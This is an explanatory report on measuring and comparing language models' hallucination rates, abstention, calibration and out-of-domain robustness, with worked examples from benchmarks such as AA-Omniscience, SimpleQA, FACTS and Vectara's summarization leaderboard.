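# Hallucination rates and out-of-domain robustness in comparing language models

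## What are hallucination and out-of-domain robustness, and why compare models by them?

Language models are programs that generate text, and people choosing between them usually start from an average score on a set of tests. Two kinds of failure are hard to see in that average. One is hallucination, in which a model presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source does not support. The other is poor out-of-domain robustness, which means that a model's performance drops on material unlike its training data.

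Suppose an insurance firm wants a model to answer its staff's questions about regulations and policy terms. It tests two models on 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. On the other 40, the first model guesses and is wrong every time, while the second gives 10 wrong answers and replies 30 times that it does not know. The two models have equal accuracy, which is the share of all questions a model gets right. But staff using the first model would get wrong answers to 40% of their questions, in the same tone as the right ones. Staff using the second would get wrong answers to 10% and have to look up another 30% themselves. If staff ask about a line of business that the 100 questions did not cover, either model's accuracy may fall below 60%.

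### Hallucination

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines a hallucination as output that looks credible but is either factually wrong or unfaithful to the context given with the request. The first kind is a factuality error. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, gives an example from a 1963 Arkansas court case, *Loveless v. Diehl*. The farm at issue was in Faulkner County, but a model might place it in Polk County. The second kind is a faithfulness error, in which the output departs from a document or other source in the model's input. For example, a model might summarize a contract with a 60-day notice period and give the period as 30 days.

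Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, that a statement can be true but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. Suppose a company history dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1816. A summary that corrects the date to 1815 without saying so is true but unfaithful, while one that repeats 1816 is faithful but false. They therefore treat hallucination as a property of a particular set of outputs judged against particular evidence, not a fixed trait of a model. A model's hallucination rate means little without the name of the test that produced it.

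Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same split between factuality and faithfulness, and ranks contradiction of established knowledge as the most common kind of hallucination. Other papers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reads the overlap between these schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further than most and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. This broader definition is defensible, because a process that produces lucky guesses will also produce wrong ones. But a test that compares answers with a key cannot detect lucky guesses, and under the definition this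 report gives above, a correct answer from memory counts as correct however the model arrived at it.

In a reasoning mistake, the model starts from the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, it may read a 60-day notice period and the date of a letter correctly, then miscount the days. Working more carefully can fix a miscount, but it cannot recover the name of a county that the model never learned. A grader who sees only the final answer often cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or lacked the fact. Tests of recall reduce this problem by asking for names, dates and numbers that require little reasoning.

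A model deceives deliberately only if it has the correct answer available and outputs a false one in order to mislead. The definition of hallucination doesn't include intent, so a count of false answers is not evidence of deception. One example of such evidence would be a model answering the same question correctly once a false answer no longer brings any advantage.

### Abstention and calibration

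An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. The prompt in AA-Omniscience tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and the grading rules define an admission fairly broadly. In one example, the question is who originally proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. A model that says it does not know, but adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as abstaining, even though Ginet is the right answer.

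Whether a model abstains on the right questions depends on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 500 answers with 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if 400 are right and overconfident if only 250 are. A firm can have a well-calibrated model abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold, but this does little if calibration is poor, because sound answers and guesses have the same confidence. Jackson and colleagues use the term "calibration" more loosely. Their test doesn't collect confidence figures, so they infer calibration from how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

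### The training domain

A language model gains most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Further training then shapes how it responds. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes these later stages for a small model from the company Liquid AI. After pretraining, the team trained the model on step-by-step reasoning data, fine-tuned it on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. During reinforcement learning, they made 25 versions of the model, each specialised in an area such as mathematics or tool use, and merged them into one. They did this partly to restore any mathematical ability lost during training in tool use, so further training in one area can evidently reduce performance in another.

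"Training domain" can therefore mean either everything in the pretraining text, including its subjects, languages, formats and dates, or, more narrowly, the tasks used in later training stages. Estonian contract law might well appear in the pretraining text but not in the later tasks. Developers seldom publish a full account of either, so outsiders mostly have to infer what each includes.

The clearest boundary of a model's training domain is its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A question about the terms of a regulation that a government first drafted and adopted in September 2026 is therefore outside its training domain. Without a search tool, the model should abstain. If it supplies plausible terms instead, it has hallucinated. A model can also show poor robustness without stating anything false, for example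 by misreading an unfamiliar type of form or writing faulty code in a rare programming language.

### Failure modes, and what an average leaves out

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong. Failure modes differ in how often they happen, how much harm they do, and how likely someone is to notice them in time. At the insurance firm, the second model often abstains, but each abstention takes up only a few minutes and is impossible to miss. A wrong notice period might cause the firm to lose a claim, and the error could go unnoticed for months.

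Errors are harder to notice when no person reads the output. Belikova and Rykov warn that when several models work in sequence, an unfaithful intermediate result can pass into other tools, stored memory or the next model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test of legal work in which any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if the work meets other criteria.

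Average accuracy is not enough to answer any of the three questions. It counts both wrong answers and abstentions as "not correct", so it favours models that guess, since some guesses are right. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. But Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5 to 81%. This share is the conditional hallucination rate, one of several ways to count hallucinations. Per 1,000 questions, each model gave 390 right answers, with about 390 wrong answers from Grok 4 and about 490 from GPT-5.

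A better measure is the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives the difference as a percentage of all questions. Models that behave differently can still get the same net score, however. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the conditional hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, the newer model gave about 18 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones, so the net scores were level. A student revising for a quiz might prefer the newer model, but a firm that loses money on each wrong answer and can cheaply look up what the model leaves blank would not.

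Composite scores cover even more abilities with one number. The best known for language models is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, breaks the Index down by category. In a snapshot from November 2026, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A buyer who needs help with science would learn little from the overall score.

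The hallucination rate counts for only 5% of the total in version 5.0.1 of the Index. If two models are equal except that one gives a wrong answer every time it lacks the right one and the other never does, their Index scores will differ by five points.

In September 2026, two real models presented a choice similar to the insurance firm's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied at 53 on the Index, but Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 72.6% for Fable 5.1. The tie ended with the next revision of the Index, version 5.0, because Artificial Analysis had changed the mix of tests. A table from Google DeepMind gives Astra 57 and Fable 5.1 49 on that version.

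### Does general capability predict factual reliability?

Jackson and colleagues tested this directly by giving 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test was closed-book, so the models answered from memory without documents or search. They plotted each model's net score against its place on the Intelligence Index. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. They concluded that overall capability does not reliably predict either strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate.

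MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had strong Index scores but poor net scores because they hallucinated so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scored well behind the leaders on most general tests, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast, which were both more capable overall. The comparison was fair because the Index then consisted of ten other tests and did not include AA-Omniscience.

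The argument relies on named exceptions rather than a correlation coefficient. These exceptions show that a buyer cannot pick a reliable model from its Index score, but they do not show how weak the relation is across all 36 models. A second result in the paper suggests why the relation is weak. Among models with published sizes, larger ones had higher accuracy but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Size seems to increase a model's knowledge, but how the model responds when it lacks the answer appears to depend on other things, probably including the later stages of its training.

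Newer models have since overtaken every model in that study. Artificial Analysis still publishes the same plot, but it can no longer serve as an independent check on the 2025 finding, because the current Index includes AA-Omniscience at a weight of 15% (10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination). A model that does well on AA-Omniscience now rises on both axes, which accounts for some of the association between them.

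The separate rankings for accuracy and hallucination are more informative, and they suggest that the finding still holds for hallucination. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), but other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share first place at 4%, although Google DeepMind's table puts them nine points apart on the Index, at 59 and 50. (The hallucination rates are for Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Argon at high, which may not be the settings behind the Index scores.) LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. Artificial Analysis previously listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place at 1%. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it can reach such a rate only by abstaining on nearly all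 the rest, which means it rarely gives wrong answers but isn't very useful.

Among the most capable models, hallucination rates have sometimes risen and sometimes fallen as Index scores improved. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the Index in 2026, its hallucination rate rose to 50%, which The Decoder attributed to the model answering more often when uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the Index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and its accuracy rose by four points.

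## What does a hallucination rate count?

Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct. Other publishers divide the wrong answers by all the questions, or only by those the model tried to answer. For Claude Fable 5.2, the three rates are 57%, 12% and 13%.

### Counting the answers

In AA-Omniscience, a second language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect, or abstained. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a reliable source, the response is graded as abstained.

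Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, and N their total. Five measures follow from these counts. The last column gives their values for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort.

| Measure | Formula | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 79% |
| Overall error rate | i / N | 12% |
| Error rate when answering | i / (c + p + i) | 13% |
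| Conditional hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 57% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 67 |

The accuracy (79%) and net score (67) come from the AA-Omniscience v1.1 leaderboard, and the other figures are derived from them. The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, so the model got 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, and wrong answers make up 12/21 = 57% of those. If no answers were partly correct, the model abstained on the remaining 9% and attempted 91%, so 12/91 = 13% of its attempts were wrong. Partly correct answers would change only this last rate, which would be 12% if they made up the whole 9%.

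Artificial Analysis rounds both published figures, so the true share of wrong answers could be anywhere from 11% to 13%. The conditional rate is more uncertain because it divides by a small number, and could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Both figures must also come from the same configuration. At high effort, one of the lower settings, Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64. Combining the maximum-effort accuracy with the high-effort net score would wrongly imply that 15% of the answers were wrong and that the conditional rate was 71%. The configuration also includes a fallback, which passes some requests to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in its place.

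Even careful publications mix up the denominators. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those percentages add up to more than 100%, so they make sense only if 88% is the conditional rate. Multiplying it by the 46% of questions that the model did not get right gives an overall error rate of about 40%, which fits the published net score of 13 after rounding.

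### How a better model can have a higher rate

Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its conditional rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions on which it had abstained, it has 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The model has become more useful without making any new mistakes, but its conditional rate has risen to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

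This is why the most accurate model on a leaderboard can have a high conditional rate. As accuracy rises, the denominator shrinks to the questions that are hardest for the model. The rate is useful for showing what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but it does not measure how often a user will receive a wrong one.

A tiny model can have the opposite profile. LFM3-1.7B has a conditional rate of 8%. If it got 5% of the questions right, it would give wrong answers to 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions. It would then have attempted only 12.6% of the questions, and 60% of its answers would be wrong. Fable 5.2's conditional rate is seven times as high, but its answers are much more reliable.

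Two models in the original AA-Omniscience results show a milder version of this. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a conditional rate of 26%, while GPT-5's conditional rate was 81%. Haiku gave about 220 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, fewer than half as many as GPT-5. But Haiku attempted only around 40% of the questions, and each model was wrong on roughly half of those it attempted. Haiku's conditional rate was much lower because it abstained more often, so the gap does not show that its answers were more trustworthy.

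A model that always abstains has a conditional rate of zero, and its error rate when answering is undefined because it gives no answers. Its net score is also zero, since it has no right or wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation of the net score that such a model would have ranked fourth, but no real model came close to always abstaining. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. A score of zero would have ranked so high partly because the questions were hard for the models of 2025. The leader now scores 67, so a zero would be far less impressive.

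Removing easy questions also affects the measures differently. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to help distinguish between models, and most net scores fell. Removing a question that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy and raises its overall error rate, but doesn't change its conditional rate, because that formula excludes correct answers.

### Rates per claim and per response

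The formulas above work for short answers, which are either right or wrong as a whole. A 200-word biography may contain twenty separate claims, so errors in longer answers can be counted per claim or per response. The rate per claim is the share of all claims that are false. The rate per response is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the rate per response to fit long answers into their theory, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors each response contains.

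Longer answers raise the hallucination rate per response. If every claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with n claims has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ of containing at least one falsehood. That is 10% for five claims, 33% for twenty and 64% for fifty. A model that writes more will therefore look worse, even if its claims are just as reliable. In practice, errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of the details wrong. For the same rate per claim, clustering puts the errors in fewer responses, so the rate per response rises more slowly with length than the formula implies.

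The rate per claim can move the other way. If 2 out of 10 claims are false, the rate is 20%. If the model adds 10 safe claims, such as which country a famous city is in, the rate falls to 10%, but the reader still receives 2 false claims.

One remedy is to choose in advance which facts to check. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask for an overview of about 200 words that must include three named details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The grader first checks whether the response broadly matches a description of the subject, then marks each of the three details. Padding does not improve the mark for the details. However, an omitted detail counts as incorrect, just like a false one, so the result does not separate omissions from errors. A false claim about anything else can also go unnoticed if the response is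 broadly on topic.

None of these rates measures how serious or convincing an error is. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) made 800 images in which the thing asked about was missing, illegible or impossible to determine, such as the time on an unreadable clock. They recorded how often each of nine models that read images made something up, and separately scored from 1 to 5 how confident and specific its inventions were. Models that differed in how often they made things up did not always differ in the same way on this score. A rate alone would count a hedged guess and an elaborate false description as the same error.

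### Penalties for wrong answers

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, but a test could set any penalty. With a penalty of L, one wrong answer cancels L right answers, and the score becomes 100 × (c − L × i) / N. With the figures above, Fable 5.2 would score 67 at a penalty of 1, 43 at 3 and −29 at 9. Above a penalty of about 6.6, it would score lower than a model that always abstains. These calculations assume that its answers stay the same, but a model might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

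The penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose that its answer has a probability q of being right. Answering gains 1 point with probability q and loses L points with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q − L(1 − q).

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if q − L(1 − q) is greater than 0, which rearranges to

q > L / (1 + L).

With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. To work backwards from a threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t). (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

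A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. KGHaluBench awards one point for each correct detail, up to three, and one point for an abstention. A model should therefore answer if it expects to get more than one detail right, which corresponds to a threshold of one third, or a penalty of half a point for a wrong answer. A firm that needs 90% reliability would want a much higher threshold.

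### Does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

Accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so its threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on this, comparing a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or blank one. Even a wild guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while saying "I don't know" always earns nothing.

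The argument also depends on developers considering these scores when they choose data, training methods and models for release. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale. By their reading of its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations. They conclude that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the mainstream tests that reward guessing. Better knowledge will not remove the problem either. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no answer that a model could find.

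The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it was more accurate but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

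It is hard to dispute that when a test scores only accuracy, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Whether this explains why hallucinations persist is less certain, because that depends on how strongly developers pursue accuracy. The evidence for that is mostly indirect, such as which benchmarks developers report when they release a model. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that abstains more and accept lower accuracy on such a test.

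### Stating the confidence target

Kalai and colleagues want each question in mainstream benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues would state the target in the question because they think people will never agree on a single correct penalty. If a test hides its penalty, a high one favours cautious models and a low one favours bold models, so the choice of penalty partly decides the winner. If the question states the target, one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by repeating the questions with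 different targets and comparing the results, without asking for confidence figures.

In the *Nature* paper, researchers tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, the safeguard reduced the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. A developer guided by accuracy would have rejected it. But with a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 28, and the other three models improved too.

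The safeguard also raised net scores when the question stated the penalty. So applying a penalty reversed the assessment of the safeguard, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Both models evidently adjusted to the rule, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

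The *Nature* paper acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model, so a test that always states one may not predict how the model behaves without one. Models do seem to have their own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then gave it the option to abstain without naming a threshold. The lower its confidence, the more often it abstained, and confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternatives, including question difficulty. But users cannot see this built-in threshold, and it may not suit their purpose, which is a good reason to test models both with and without a stated threshold.

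Another objection is that some models do not follow the target in the prompt. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tested thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 in prompts that asked two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, to write long answers about 36 subjects. Higher thresholds did not consistently reduce errors. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow such targets also failed, and the hallucination rate stayed about the same whatever the target.

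*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to the training method. For each question, the method samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. The rewards are −1 and 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −9 and 0 if it is 9. After the division, both cases give −1 and +1, so the model never learns that one penalty is harsher. The researchers removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have made training unstable.

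As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. This shows that a single model can learn to respond to different targets, but training doesn't guarantee that it will meet them. At the 90% target, its accuracy was still 9 percentage points too low. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, accuracy when answering fell below the target by an average of 38 percentage points.

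Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out many differences between them. Kalai and colleagues call it a "false trichotomy", though they prefer it to a division into right and wrong. A model may hedge, ask what the user meant, or say that a birthday is in autumn instead of naming a day. Some errors also do more harm than others. The *Nature* paper contrasts an invented expansion of an acronym with a false figure for a lift's maximum load. A test with a penalty for errors treats both alike unless the tester sets the penalty separately for each question.

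### Plotting error against coverage

Even with a well-chosen penalty, a single score can hide why one model beats another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Across all questions, the first has a lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) but also lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). Neither figure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. If the second answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, it might also get 99% of them right.

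Each score assigns a value to an abstention. Accuracy counts it the same as a wrong answer, the overall error rate counts it the same as a right one, and the net score places it halfway between. A model can therefore lower its overall error rate by withholding answers at random.

The alternative is to separate coverage, the share of questions the model answers, from risk, its error rate on those answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading errors against refusals to classify. El-Yaniv and Wiener later framed the problem in terms of risk and coverage.

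To draw the curve, a tester has the model answer every question and give a confidence for each answer, then keeps only the answers above some threshold. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and a lower curve is better. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. If 16 of its 80 most confident answers are wrong, the risk at 80% coverage is 20%. If 5 of its 50 most confident answers are wrong, the risk at 50% coverage is 10%. With perfect confidence estimates, all 30 wrong answers would rank last, and the risk would be zero up to 70% coverage. With useless estimates, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%.

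*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of measuring Qwen-7B's confidence in its answers on ARC-Challenge, a science test. The first used the average probability that the model assigned to the text of an answer, and the second had the model check its own answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the error rate was 36.9% with the first method and 27.1% with the second. For a user who could accept an error rate of no more than 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions with the first method, but 46.3% with the second.

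The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A low area is good, but the average includes levels that a given user would never choose, and two curves with the same area can cross. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are easier to use because a firm can pick the level nearest to its needs.

Some models offer only one level of coverage, the share of questions they answer. Zhang and colleagues found this with TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. The model's coverage barely changed even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. To compare it fairly with a model without this training, they adjusted the other model's threshold until their coverage matched. The TruthRL model made fewer errors because it got more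 answers right. It was no better at choosing when to abstain, since about 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for the other model when that model used a strong confidence estimate based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning.

Comparing GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA at similar coverage (the share of questions answered) shows a buyer that the two OpenAI models have almost equal knowledge. When told to guess, both answered nearly every question, with error rates of 78% for GPT-5-mini and 80% for o4-mini. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions and was wrong on 57% of those, while o4-mini answered 97% and was wrong on 79%. These rates make GPT-5-mini look far more reliable, but they cover very different shares of the test. GPT-5-mini's advantage is that it can operate at the lower coverage, where its answers are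 more often right.

A buyer without access to a model's confidence estimates can still find several points on its curve by repeating a test with different stated targets, provided the model responds to them. Results at different reasoning efforts are a poor substitute. Fable 5.2 answers roughly 90% of the questions at each of its three best-scoring settings on AA-Omniscience, so these results show almost nothing about how reliable it would be if it answered only half.

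## How do the main hallucination tests work?

The main hallucination tests imitate different situations, such as recalling a fact, answering from a supplied document, holding a conversation or producing a finished piece of work. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two sets of factual questions. The model got 31% right on the set it had to answer from memory and 73% right on the set for which it could search the web. Neither result is much use for predicting how faithfully it would summarize a contract.

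### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience covers facts that people need in their jobs. Jackson and colleagues chose six fields, including law, health and software engineering, that depend on precise facts and together account for 44% of US wages. They built an automated agent to write questions from official documentation and other recognised publications, and people reviewed the results.

The agent also revised or dropped unsuitable questions. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Because many cases have addressed it, the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because even a skilled Python programmer would have no reason to know it. To keep the test difficult, Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many companies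 and used the results to choose the final 6,000. Fewer than 2% of these depend on information that first became available in 2025, so a model with an older knowledge cutoff is at little disadvantage.

The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than did the three alternatives that Jackson and colleagues tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable grader, and most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point as a result.

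When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at only 4.8. Within a year, newer models could answer many of the questions easily, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions for v1.1. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from this harder set, so it isn't comparable with scores from the original.

At launch, Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private. Published questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. A contaminated model would probably score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis compared the two sets for 86 models at the launch of v1.1, public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, and scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991). Models in general do not seem to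 have benefited from the questions being public, though a boost of a few points for one model would barely change either figure.

The results apply to hard questions asked with a prompt that tells the model to abstain when unsure. Users will get fewer wrong answers on easier questions, but they may get more without that instruction.

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, covers more general knowledge. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that about 3% of the original test is probably faulty and that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search already gets 95.1% right. Tests of this kind can therefore barely distinguish between models that can search, and are mainly useful for comparing what models know from memory.

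Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports SimpleQA Verified scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores measure accuracy, so they show that Gemini 3 Pro recalls more facts, but not that it makes fewer false statements.

The FACTS suite, which Google runs with the data science platform Kaggle, has four parts. One of them, FACTS Parametric, is another closed-book test, with 2,104 questions. ("Parametric" knowledge is what a model can recall from its parameters, the numbers set during training.) Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and picked the less common ones. They then kept only those that five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had all got wrong. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, so the models' training data very probably included it, and three people checked each question.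 One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series. (It was Tommy Morgan.)

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on FACTS Parametric, at 76%. Further down, the accuracy ranking is less informative because models abstain at different rates. GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31%, but GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% of the questions, compared with 14% for Opus. When they did answer, GPT-5 mini was right about 50% of the time and Opus about 36%. GPT-5 mini doesn't necessarily know more, since it answered only about a third of the questions and probably chose easier ones.

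Cheng and colleagues chose questions that five open-weight models got wrong, which may also affect the ranking. These questions will tend to be hard for those five and closely related models, so the test may understate their knowledge compared with that of models from Google or OpenAI.

### Answering from a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. It gives each model an article and asks for a factual summary that uses only the article, draws no inferences and is no longer than 20% of the original. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of all summaries.

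The prompt also gives the model a set sentence to use if it cannot summarize the text, and these refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate. Suppose a model refuses the 100 hardest articles out of 1,000 and hallucinates in 45 of its 900 summaries. Its rate is 5%, but if it had attempted the other 100 and hallucinated in 30 of them, its rate would have been 7.5%. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models leaves out any with an answer rate below 95%.

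The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles. Over time, the best models' hallucination rates became too similar to tell the models apart. In late 2025, Vectara introduced a set of more than 7,700 articles, and the rates were much higher. The new articles can be as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and about half of them are complex. One of the simpler articles is a first-person account of panic attacks, while one of the complex ones comes from a processor manual and explains which pins control how the processor starts up.

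Rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. Longer articles may have had higher rates partly because the limit on summary length grows with the article. A 500-word article allows a 100-word summary, but a 20,000-word article allows a 4,000-word one, which has many more places for an unsupported claim. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly. A model whose rate went from 2% on the old version to 8% on the new one has not necessarily become less faithful.

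Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, when Vectara launched the new version of the leaderboard. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all above 10% too. Vectara describes these as "thinking" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Perhaps they are more likely to add inferences of their own, which the prompt forbids, but the leaderboard does not test this explanation.

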